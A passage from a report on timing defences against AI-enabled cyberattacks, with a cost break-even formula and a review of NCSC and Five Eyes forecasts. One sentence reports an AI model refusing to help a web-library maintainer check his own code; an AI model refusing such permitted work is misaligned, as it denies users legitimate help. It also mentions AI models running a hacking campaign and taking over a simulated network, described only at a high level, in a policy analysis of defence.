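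Neither simulation models how people respond to a warning. Bova and colleagues list "motivated reasoning" among the barriers to good testing. When a deadline is close, staff may dismiss a first warning as a false positive and spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal, so a developer can detect a crossing on time and still respond late.

### Acting too early and acting too late

A company that acts early is certain to lose something, because it has to pay for safeguards, delay a product or refuse customers who have good reasons to use it. In one small example, Claude Fable refused to help the maintainer of a web library check his own code. A company that waits avoids these losses until attackers arrive, but the defences then take just as long to build as they would have earlier.

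To compare the two, let C be the cost of the defences, h the harm per month without them, and p the chance that misuse comes. Let E be the number of extra months of exposure that waiting would cause. Acting now costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if misuse never comes, and C + hE if it does. Acting now is cheaper on average when:

p > C ÷ (C + hE)

Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports government research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year. Suppose AI misuse would raise that by 10%, or about £122 million a month, and that a national defence programme would cost £500 million. The 10% and the £500 million are invented. Suppose also that any misuse would begin six months from now.

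| Time to build defences | Time until misuse is noticed | Harm per month | Extra exposure from waiting | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | None | £122 million | 1 week | 94% |
| 3 months | 3 months | £122 million | 6 months | 40% |
| 12 months | 3 months | £122 million | 9 months | 31% |
| 12 months | 3 months | £1.22 billion | 9 months | 4% |

If defenders can see an attack at once and fix the problem in a week, they can afford to wait until they are almost certain of misuse. Slow defences and late detection lower the break-even probability to 30–40%, and a tenfold increase in harm lowers it to 4%. Given the earlier estimate of a one-in-three chance of misuse by the end of the year, the government should start the 12-month programme at once but could put off the three-month one.

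The average also doesn't show how unevenly the harm falls. Constantin reports that one attack in 2025 cost Jaguar Land Rover about £196 million directly, nearly two fifths of the cost of the imaginary programme. A government may reasonably pay extra to avoid a few losses of that size, as people do when they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

The formula leaves out the credibility lost through false warnings. Suppose 80% of companies act on a first warning, but only 60% act on the next one if the first proves false. The second warning, which may be correct, then protects a quarter fewer companies. An evaluator can limit this damage by publishing a probability. A company told of a 30% chance of misuse has less reason to feel misled when none occurs, although many people will remember only the warning.

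Early action also doesn't have to be burdensome. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) asks organisations to reduce their exposure to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access and rehearse for incidents. These steps would help against ordinary criminals even if AI attacks never came, so a low probability of such attacks is enough to justify them. Restricting a model for everyone is much more burdensome, and should require either a higher probability or a much larger possible harm.

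### How well forecasters have done

The NCSC has published forecasts about AI and hacking for long enough that we can check them. In January 2024, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* judged that attackers were unlikely to achieve the more advanced uses of AI before 2025. It expected AI to help little or not at all with lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). As far as public evidence shows, that was right. The first documented hacking campaign carried out mostly by AI came in September 2025. The NCSC also stated its main assumption, that there would be no major AI breakthrough, so readers knew what would make the forecast unreliable.

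The next assessment, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, appeared in May 2025. Many of its predictions were very safe. For example, it said it was "almost certain" that AI would continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective. It also said AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws and increase attacks on unpatched systems. The PaperCut campaign was an attack on unpatched systems.

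The NCSC's boldest judgement was that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks was "unlikely to 2027". The known campaigns don't contradict it, but the wording is ambiguous. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-secured simulated network without human help. Some readers could count that as the "development" of such an attack, while others could object that a setup error gave the model a head start or that the NCSC meant real attacks. It's also unclear whether "to 2027" includes 2027. And if "unlikely" means 25 to 35%, a single such attack wouldn't show that the forecast was bad.

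The newest forecasts accompany the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) and run to 2028. The NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by then. This forecast can be scored because the event is fairly specific and the probability range is known, although people may disagree about what counts as "AI-powered". The headline of the agency's own press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", which weakens the forecast by leaving out both the probability and the ransomware.

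The NCSC's chief executive also warned in November of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, as Martin reported. Nobody can score this warning because it doesn't include a number. It could have used figures from the same annual review, such as the 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026. "A 70% chance of more than 120 in the next year" would have made the same point and been easy to check.

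The Five Eyes statement of 22 June 2026 is even harder to judge. The heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US wrote that frontier AI would transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Three months later, Martin noted that the nature of the transformation remained unclear. Two months after that, the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Some readers would take this as proof that the agencies were right within five months, while others would say that more attacks on familiar weaknesses are not a transformation. The statement included no event or probability that could settle the disagreement. Its purpose was to make executives act, and it may have done that well, but it adds very little to the agencies' record as forecasters.

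Forecasts of AI capability are easier to check, and recent expectations of AI's hacking ability have been too low. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends AISI had fitted to its cyber tasks. AISI doesn't offer those trends as predictions, but anyone who used them as predictions expected too little progress. Later models solved Zero Energy sooner than the UK government had expected.

An evaluator could therefore reasonably halve the reliability delay in the worked estimate, which would move the middle date from May 2027 to early February. There is much less reason to shorten the adoption delay, because few forecasts of misuse have been specific enough to score, and the NCSC's cautious ones have held up so far.
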